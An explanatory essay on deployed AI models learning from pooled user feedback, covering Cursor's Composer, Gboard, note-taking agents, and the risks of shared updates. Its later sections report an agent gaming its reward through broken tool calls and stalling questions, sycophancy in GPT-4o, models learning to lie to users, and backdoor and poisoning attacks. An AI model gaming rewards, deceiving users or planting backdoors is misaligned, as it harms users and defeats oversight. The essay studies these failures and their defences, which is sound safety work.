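Cursor didn't publish starting rates, margins of error or the number of cycles these changes took. If users had previously sent a dissatisfied follow-up to 10% of replies and the change is relative, the new rate is about 9.7%. Some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups may come from the shorter wait, since people are more patient with a fast assistant. The edits that remained in the code are better evidence that the work itself improved.

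These gains are what remained after some setbacks. Composer also learned to earn rewards without helping users, and Cursor had to change the reward to stop this.

Composer currently receives most of its feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Each version would learn from fewer users if it had its own weights.

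### What Cursor did next

Cursor's next large improvement came mostly from other methods. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, credits a longer and harder training run with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and doesn't mention the five-hour cycle. In one kind of synthetic task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's tests determine the reward.

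Developers can make such tasks as hard as they like. When Composer 2.5 began to get most of its problems right during training, Cursor responded by continually selecting and creating harder ones. But users bring whatever work they have, and a capable model already does much of it well.

Composer 2.5 also learned from written hints, because a single mistake hardly affects the final reward for a task that runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens. When the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point in the transcript and measured how the reminder changed the model's predictions. Cursor then trained the model to make the changed predictions without the reminder. Kleine Buening and colleagues used much the same method, with users' replies in place of hints.

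The resulting model scored 63.2% on Cursor's benchmark, close to leading models such as Claude Opus 4.7 (64.8%), according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. In a separate set of coding tests, tasks cost an average of $0.44 with the fast version of Composer 2.5 and $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

Composer 2.5 and Composer 2 both started from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. If Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Kimi's original weights, it lost any changes that training on live users' interactions had made to Composer 2, unless it trained on those interactions again. Pooled updates accumulate only while a company keeps building on the weights that contain them.

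### Keyboards and recommendations

Other companies were learning from users at large scale well before Cursor, with much smaller models. Google used federated averaging, the method that McMahan and colleagues introduced, to train next-word prediction for Gboard, its phone keyboard. In *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction*, Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 1.4 million weights in 3,000 rounds. About 1.5 million phones processed 600 million sentences over four to five days.

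On text from users' phones, the network trained on phones predicted the next word correctly on its first guess 15.8% of the time. The same network trained on a server with logged text scored 15.0%, and the older method of counting word sequences scored 12.5%. Most of the gain over the older method therefore came from using a neural network, and a smaller part came from training on phones. Training on phones helped because the text there was closer to what people really type.

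Google kept using this approach, and by 2023 all of Gboard's neural networks for next-word prediction had a mathematical limit on how much any one user could affect them, according to Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*.

Gboard shows that pooling parameter updates from over a million devices works in a commercial product. It is weaker evidence that this would work for chat models, because a trillion-weight model is about 700,000 times as large as Gboard's. Predicting what a user will type is also unusually easy to learn from, since the user types the correct answer a moment later.

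Recommendation systems get feedback almost as quickly, because a user clicks on an item or scrolls past it. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2014) describes a system for a site with over 750 million daily users. Training the model every day instead of every week reduced its prediction error by about 1%.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, described a faster system called Monolith in 2022. Monolith stores a separate list of numbers for each user and each item. As people click, it updates the lists involved, and about once a minute it sends the changed lists to the machines that serve users. It updates the rest of the network, which all users share, about once a day. A click on a cooking video changes little that the system stores about football, so frequent updates cause much less interference than they would in a language model, where most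 weights help with many subjects. Lin and colleagues designed their sparse memory to keep what it stores about different subjects separate in the same way.

Minute-by-minute updates help a recommendation system because what it tracks changes that fast. A video posted this morning has no viewing history until its first few thousand viewers create one. The system gains current facts about videos and audiences, much as a chat model would learn about a new tax form from pooled updates. There is no reason to think the updates also make the recommendation system better at reasoning.

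### Chat models

The makers of chat models mostly use conversations to train later versions. OpenAI uses consumers' conversations this way unless they opt out. In describing Tab, Jackson and colleagues say most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new model every few months. No maker of a leading chat model appears to have announced a cycle like Composer's for its main model.

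In a post on 17 February 2026, Elon Musk announced a version of Grok, xAI's chat model, that would improve every week from use and feedback, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a vendor's blog post and so a weak source. A company can improve a product weekly without pooling anything from its deployed copies, for example by rewriting the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, adding a filter, or training on a few hundred examples that its staff have written.

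In an earlier statement, after Grok 3 posted antisemitic remarks on X, xAI said that X's millions of users let it "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved", CBS News reported. The statement describes a process in which users find the faults and developers decide how to fix them. This can be fast when a fault is public and embarrassing, but it would probably miss a mistake that a thousand people notice separately and nobody posts about.

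Musk has also announced models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of 2026, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Such frequent releases would make pooling through weights less useful, because the company could not carry the old model's accumulated updates over to the new one. It could still keep the users' text and train each new model on it.

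SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, trained Grok 4.5 jointly with Cursor on trillions of tokens of Cursor data that record how programmers and agents work with code, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July 2026). That is about a thousand times as much data as Cursor collects in one of Composer's five-hour cycles, but users saw the benefit only when the new model came out.

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, as The Information reported in *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The product became Grok Build in November but kept the software that runs its agents, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Cursor had said in July that it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size. It has not said whether these models still learn from users every few hours.

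### Learning through notes

Many companies let their agents keep notes instead of updating the weights, as Anthropic does with its managed agents. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* counts more than 20 startups whose main business is some form of learning from use. It reports that notes and revised instructions are spreading first because they are cheap and because people can read them and undo mistakes. It predicts that weight updates will catch on first in work with high volume, high value and clear feedback, which describes Cursor's work well.

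Tablan and colleagues' simulated bank, from July 2026, provides some of the clearest measurements of what notes can do. The agents had 97 customer requests and four tries at each:

| Agent | Success rate | Requests solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large without notes | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, told only whether it had succeeded | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, shown corrections after failures | 17.0% | 32 |
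| Mistral Large, reading Claude Sonnet 5's notes | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 without notes | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown corrections after failures | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral Large's notes | 31.4% | 46 |

Mistral did better with Sonnet's notes than Sonnet did without notes. The right information about a job can apparently make up for a large difference in ability between models. Better reasoning did not substitute for that information, since Sonnet without notes failed all four attempts at 57 requests.

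However, the notes helped mainly when an agent met the same request again. All the agents attempted every request once before starting the second round. By the end of the first round, an agent had notes from almost a hundred other requests, but these hardly helped. Mistral solved 9 requests in that round with notes and corrections, compared with 6 without notes. It solved 18 in the second round and 23 in the fourth, when it was repeating the same requests. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this reflects the benchmark, in which each request depends on its own decisive rule, so notes about one customer's credit card don't help with another customer's mortgage.

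Mistral could also misuse or overlook notes. After solving a request, it solved it again on the next try 88% of the time with notes based only on success or failure, but 65% of the time with notes based on corrections. The correction notes covered many more requests, including ones Mistral had only just learned to handle. Of the 13 requests it could sometimes solve without notes, it solved 10 with them, a loss small enough to be due to chance.

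The experiment gave the system better feedback than it would get in most workplaces, because a program judged every attempt perfectly, whereas real customers can be wrong or never reply. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition once, and they work for the company that makes the note-taking system.

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes and long prompts can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Suppose a model can consider a million tokens at once and a typical task takes up half of that, leaving 500,000 tokens for notes. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, that space lasts 50 days. By then, the developer may have released a new model that can compress the notes or hold more of them. The model can also keep detailed documents on disk and read them only when needed, so its permanent notes may grow much more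 slowly.

The essay argues against weight updates on the grounds that a day or even a month of one organisation's work is too little data to train on. Pooling partly answers this objection, because a million users supply plenty of data. But pooling works best for lessons that many users need, and if one company wants its reports in German, a one-line note is enough.

The essay accepts that notes don't make a model more intelligent, and relies on the next release for that. One commenter added that people can make their notes permanent by publishing their documentation on the open web. Developers will probably collect it, and later models will know it without being told. This is a very slow way to pool knowledge, with a delay of about a year.

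### New skills or better-tuned behaviour?

So far, live updates to weights have mostly changed how often models do things they could already do. Tab makes fewer unwanted suggestions, and users keep Composer's edits slightly more often. The version of Meta's chatbot that Han and colleagues trained on users' heart reactions became more effusive. Users may value these changes, but no published result shows a deployed model learning a new skill.

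Cursor could test for new skills by taking tasks that an early version of Composer always failed and giving them to a version that had been through hundreds of cycles. It already runs CursorBench before every release, but in the published account this is only a check that the model hasn't become worse. If the test found no new skills, the reason might be that pooling can't teach them or that Cursor's rewards are a poor way to do it. A reward given when a user keeps an edit contains very little information about how to write a better one.

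Gains from live learning are also harder to achieve than gains from a new release, because Cursor has already made the easy improvements by training the version on a huge number of problems before training it on users. A gain of 2% or 3% from users may be worth having at that stage, especially if it corrects habits that did not show up in the simulations.

The gains from notes were much larger, but they started from a much lower base. A coding model that users already pay for cannot multiply its success rate by 2.6 if it already succeeds more than 40% of the time. In the bank experiment, changing the model helped about as much as adding notes. Replacing Mistral Large with Claude Sonnet 5 raised the success rate by 18 percentage points without any notes, while learning from corrections added 11 points for Mistral and 15 for Sonnet. The two models come from different companies, so the 18-point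 gain is only a rough proxy for the gain from one release to the next.

Comparisons with new releases are also difficult because users' data now helps to produce those releases. Grok 4.5 owes some of its programming ability to Cursor's users, but its training also included reinforcement learning on problems that engineers and groups of agents had designed to be too hard for even the best models. Separating the two contributions would require training a second version without the users' data. Cursor's own benchmark can't separate them, because the developers accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code in the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on that benchmark.

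## What can go wrong when every user's data can change the shared model?

Averaging updates gives every user some influence over the weights that everyone else's copy runs on. It spreads whatever the updates contain, including bad habits, falsehoods and private facts.

### Learning to please the measure

Cursor's training on live users taught Composer, its coding agent, two ways to avoid bad rewards without writing better code. Jackson and colleagues report that one was to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor at first discarded any example with a broken call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward.

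Suppose a completed task earns +1, a failed one earns −1, and Composer completes a hard task 30% of the time. A genuine attempt then earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 on average. Examples with broken calls were dropped from training, which has the same effect as giving them a reward of 0, so a broken call earns more than a genuine attempt on any task Composer would complete less than half the time. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, a genuine attempt earns more on average.

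Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This was harder to recognise as a fault, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never penalised further questions, and the rate of edits began to drop steeply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

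Jackson and colleagues think that live training makes such exploits more likely but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and react when it doesn't get done. This is a good argument about faults that users dislike, but it doesn't apply to faults they like.

Meta's training on heart reactions is a mild example. Users often put a heart on the last message of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Han and colleagues found that the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version trained hardest on hearts. That version also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It repeatedly said goodbye to one user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a separate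 helpfulness score is high, so that a goodbye would be rewarded only at the end of a conversation, but they left this for later work.

OpenAI had a much more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they weakened the main reward, which had limited the model's tendency to please.

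OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the favorable results. Those results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also gone into the reward, so they were unlikely to reveal the problem.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy, to block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good, and sometimes to let volunteers try a version first. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction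 more weight. Doing so is hard to combine with rapid pooling, because long-term satisfaction takes weeks to measure.

### Practice at manipulation

Beyond flattery, Steinhardt worries that a model could practise deception on millions of people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary feedback can teach a model to manipulate. They repeatedly retrained a safety-trained Llama model with eight billion weights on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

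In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when they heard about it. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about whether they should travel. In another setting, simulated therapy clients wanted approval for habits that were harming them, and the model learned to give it.

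Averaging can fail to prevent this even when most users reward good advice. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy clients reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise those clients from what it knew about them, encouraged their harmful habits and advised everyone else properly. Averaging offered no protection because a model that can tell the groups apart can learn both behaviours without conflict, and it gets the highest reward by treating the groups differently. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, 2% would be 24 million people.

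The remedies they tried were disappointing. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the therapy model's behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it then learned to steer users away from booking. The therapy model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change when 2% of the clients in its training rewarded bad advice.

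Williams and colleagues simulated these users and designed them to reward bad behaviour. They concede that one of their other settings is unrealistic. Still, the results show that manipulation can emerge without anyone intending it. They also suggest that the number of copies isn't the main cause, since the model learned harmful behaviour from the reward within a few rounds of training, and the largest setting had only 76,800 starting situations. A million copies would give such a model more practice, especially with unusual kinds of people.

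### How a few users can steer everyone's model

An attacker can poison a model's training data by planting examples that change the model's behaviour. Averaging dilutes each user's contribution, but experiments on poisoned data have found that this protects the model much less than one would hope.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, by mixing in a few documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. The number of poisoned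 examples also mattered much more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models.

A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it doesn't weaken the backdoor. Pooling relies on the same property to learn rare facts. If 250 people can teach the model about a new tax form that nobody else mentions, someone with 250 accounts can probably teach it about a false one.

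Souly and colleagues also found that an attack needed more poisoned documents when each poisoned batch contained many of them. They suspect that the model needs several successive updates on the poison to learn it. If so, combining all conversations into a single update would make poisoning somewhat harder, but the model would also learn rare facts more slowly for the same reason.

An attacker who can only send prompts and rate the replies has less power, since the model writes the text that goes into training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that such an attacker can still have an effect. The researchers trained a seven-billion-weight model on 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. The model then picked the false headline in 73% of multiple-choice questions about financial news, up from 34% before the attack. Its general abilities hardly changed.

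When the model had to answer in its own words, the planted falsehoods appeared in only 16% of its answers, even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious. Insecure code was much easier to plant. With 200 malicious ratings among 2,000, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than overwriting facts it has learned. That fits the results from Cursor and Meta, where ratings mostly changed how often a model did things it could already do.

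Poisoned data can also come from users who mean no harm, such as those who paste in text from a website that someone has tampered with. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, simulated this with ten honest participants training a shared model. When 2% of everyone's data was poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time. From 6% upward, it worked about 95% of the time, and ordinary accuracy barely fell.

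### Defences and what they cost

The cheapest defence is a limit on how far any one participant can move the weights. If an update is longer than the limit, the server scales it down. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared this with more elaborate ways of combining updates. The table shows accuracy at recognising images that were spread unevenly over 1,000 participants:

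| How the server combines updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Average with a limit on each update's length | 86.6% |
| Average after dropping the highest and lowest values for each weight | 86.6% |
| Median for each weight | 84.2% |
| Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours | 46.9% |
| Two defences with a mathematical guarantee | 74.2% and 64.1% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues think researchers have exaggerated the danger. Many studies assume an attacker controls up to a quarter of the participants, which for Gboard's roughly one billion installations would mean 250 million phones. When 0.1% of participants trained on bad data, a model trained with plain averaging lost at most 2 points of accuracy in any of three tests. It lost between 4 and 10 points when 0.01% of participants tampered with their updates directly. With simple defences, the loss was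 usually under 1 point even when 1% of participants were hostile.

That conclusion applies to attacks meant to make a model worse at everything. A backdoor doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy, and 250 small updates that all change the model in the same direction can each stay under the limit. Accounts on a chat service are also much easier to obtain than phones.

Other defences filter out suspicious updates. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, two such filters, Krum and FreqFed, kept the backdoor from working when fewer than half of the participants held poisoned data, but failed when most did. They lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, got much worse results from FreqFed with up to four hostile participants out of ten. They explain that honest updates to a language model differ so much from one another that a hostile one doesn't stand out.

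Hostile updates resemble each other because they serve the same goal, so FedGraph checks for participants whose updates are too similar. It classified participants correctly 95.5% of the time, cut the success rate of most attacks to below 10% and wrongly flagged 2.33% of honest participants. At that rate, a million honest copies would lose 23,300 updates in each round. The filter might also flag honest users who have a good reason to send similar updates, such as a thousand people who all correct the same tax form. FedGraph was tested with only ten participants, which is too few to show how it would treat such a group.

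How the server weights the updates affects what an attacker needs. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which examines small groups of hospitals, points out that if a defence gives more weight to participants with more data, the point at which it fails depends on the attackers' share of the data rather than their number. A chat company that weighted conversations by length could be vulnerable to a few accounts that paste in enormous documents.

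A company can get a firm guarantee against poisoning by dividing its data among many separate models and letting them vote. Suppose 1,000 models each train on different examples, and 800 vote for one next word and 200 for another. Each poisoned example affects only one model, so an attacker would have to change at least 300 examples to produce a tie. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends guarantees of this kind to generated text, with a method for calculating how many examples an attacker would need to plant a particular harmful phrase. By its measure, supervised fine-tuning is substantially safer than training on people's preferences between answers. But each of the 1,000 models learns from only a thousandth of the users, so the company loses much of the benefit of pooling.

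### How an update can reveal private data

Federated learning leaves a user's text on their device instead of collecting it on a central cluster, but the gradient that the device sends can reveal the text. For example, suppose a layer computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ and x₂ are numbers that represent something the user typed. If the error changes at rate s as y changes, the gradient is s × x₁ for w₁, s × x₂ for w₂ and s for b. A server that receives 6, 10 and 2 can divide the first two by the third to recover x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5.

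Averaging over many examples makes these products harder to separate, but other traces are easier to read. Many language models have a separate row of input weights for each token in their vocabulary, and a row's gradient is zero unless its token occurred. The nonzero rows therefore show which words the user typed. Someone who has the model can also guess the text and adjust the guess until it produces nearly the same gradient.

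Secure aggregation lets the server learn the total of the updates without seeing any single one. Suppose devices A, B and C want to change a weight by 4, −2 and 7. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 50, A and C choose 20, and B and C choose 31, the devices send these numbers:

| Device | True change | Random numbers | Sent to the server |
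|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50 + 20 | 74 |
| B | −2 | −50 + 31 | −21 |
| C | 7 | −20 − 31 | −44 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The individual messages look random, but their total is correct. If C goes offline before sending its message, the numbers no longer cancel, so a practical system needs a way to reconstruct the missing ones. More seriously, filters against poisoning work by comparing individual updates, which the server can no longer see.

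The total can still contain a secret, and a trained model may repeat a phone number that only one person ever typed. Differential privacy limits how much the result can depend on any one user. For every possible set of results, it requires that

P(result with the user's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

and the same with the two cases swapped. Here δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, and a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.1, one user's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely, apart from δ. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000, which promises very little.

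The server meets this requirement by limiting the length of each user's update and adding random noise to the total. Suppose the limit is 1 and the noise in any direction is typically about 100. A lesson shared by 10,000 users can add up to 10,000, far more than the noise, while a lesson from one user adds at most 1 and is undetectable. This protects the phone number, but it also hides the only report of a rare drug reaction. Differential privacy therefore makes pooling less useful for rare cases, where pooling has the most to add. Repeating a rare lesson in many updates would eventually make it detectable, but each repetition weakens the user's protection.

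*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) measured how privacy noise affects a model's performance on a rare class of cases while some participants are attacking it. The F1 score combines how many of the rare cases a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. F1 was 0.722 without any attack, noise or defence, and 0.393 with an attack and a defence but no noise. Adding the noise cut it to 0.119, a fall of 70%, while overall accuracy fell by only 15%, from 0.767 to 0.651. The noise also disrupted the defence, which has to sort the values for each weight correctly to drop the highest and lowest.

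Limiting each user's influence doesn't reliably prevent poisoning, because the guarantee weakens quickly when users act together. A group of k users can change the probability of a given outcome by a factor of up to e^(kε). With 250 attackers and an ε of 0.1, that is e²⁵, or about 72 billion.

### Consent and credit

None of these methods ensures that people have agreed to the training. Users can opt out in ChatGPT's settings, but the text they paste in often belongs to or describes someone else. A doctor may enter a patient's history, or a researcher may enter a colleague's unpublished draft, and neither the patient nor the colleague controls that setting.

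In autumn 2026, researchers questioned whether their unpublished work had contributed to AI companies' results. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

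The same month, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents searching DNA databases had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a common gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them.

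Neither dispute shows that a model learned from private conversations, since ideas also spread by word of mouth and different groups often reach the same result independently. But a company that pooled its users' conversations every few hours would find such a denial much harder to support. It would need records of what went into each update, and secure aggregation would prevent it from keeping them.

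### Testing a model that keeps changing

Liu and colleagues, who developed in-cell learning, argue that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is the loss of its certification, more than the computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark results, safety reviews, tests with other software and sometimes an outside body's approval. These all apply to one exact set of weights, so after an update they no longer describe the model in use.

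In-cell learning offers a partial remedy. It stores each update separately and keeps the changes small enough that rounding the weights gives back the original release, which the company has already tested and can fall back on. The company can also withdraw an update by subtracting it, and it knows in advance how far each weight can move. But the updated model behaves differently from the original, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the original test results apply to it, so the company still has to test it.

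The check that Cursor runs on Composer every five hours can catch a sudden loss of a skill that its tests measure. It will miss a fault that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI missed sycophancy. It will also miss a backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger, and it may well miss harmful advice that only 2% of users receive.

Small losses can also add up unnoticed. Suppose a test can reliably detect a drop of 1 point, and each release is 0.05 points worse than the one before. No single release fails the test, but with a release every five hours, the model loses a full point in about four days and 7 points in a month. The company can catch this by comparing each version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

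Frequent testing also produces many false alarms. If a company runs 20 independent tests on each release and each has a 5% chance of failing a good version, a good version will fail one test on average. Investigating every failure would put the company behind schedule, so it would be tempted to make the tests more lenient.

Some tests take longer than five hours. In the earlier example of a dangerous reply that occurs once in 10 million, a trial on 1% of traffic took 29 hours, by which time the company would have released five more versions. The company could divide its releases into two levels, much as Liu and colleagues propose, with small updates that it can withdraw and occasional major versions that it tests from the beginning. But the small updates would still reach users after only the quick tests.

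An undetected fault does more damage when all copies are identical. A doctor with a mistaken belief affects one practice, and colleagues may notice the difference. When copies pool what they learn, they all acquire the mistake in the same update, and no unaffected copy remains for comparison. A service that receives 2.5 billion messages a day answers about 520 million in the five hours before the next version is ready. If a bad update spoils one reply in 10,000, about 52,000 people could get a bad answer in that time.

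The company could test each update on 1% of the copies first. The other copies would keep running the older model during the trial, so they would learn later and their feedback would be about that model. Longer trials would catch more faults, but they would also further slow the learning that pooling is meant to speed up.

Identical copies are easier to repair, since one older set of weights can correct them all. But restoring older weights also discards the useful lessons learned since then, and conversations with the faulty version may still be in the training data. If the fault is a backdoor, the company may not know how far back to go. The company could instead train the model further on clean data, but when Souly and colleagues gave a poisoned model at least 1,700 more updates on clean text, the backdoor weakened only slowly.
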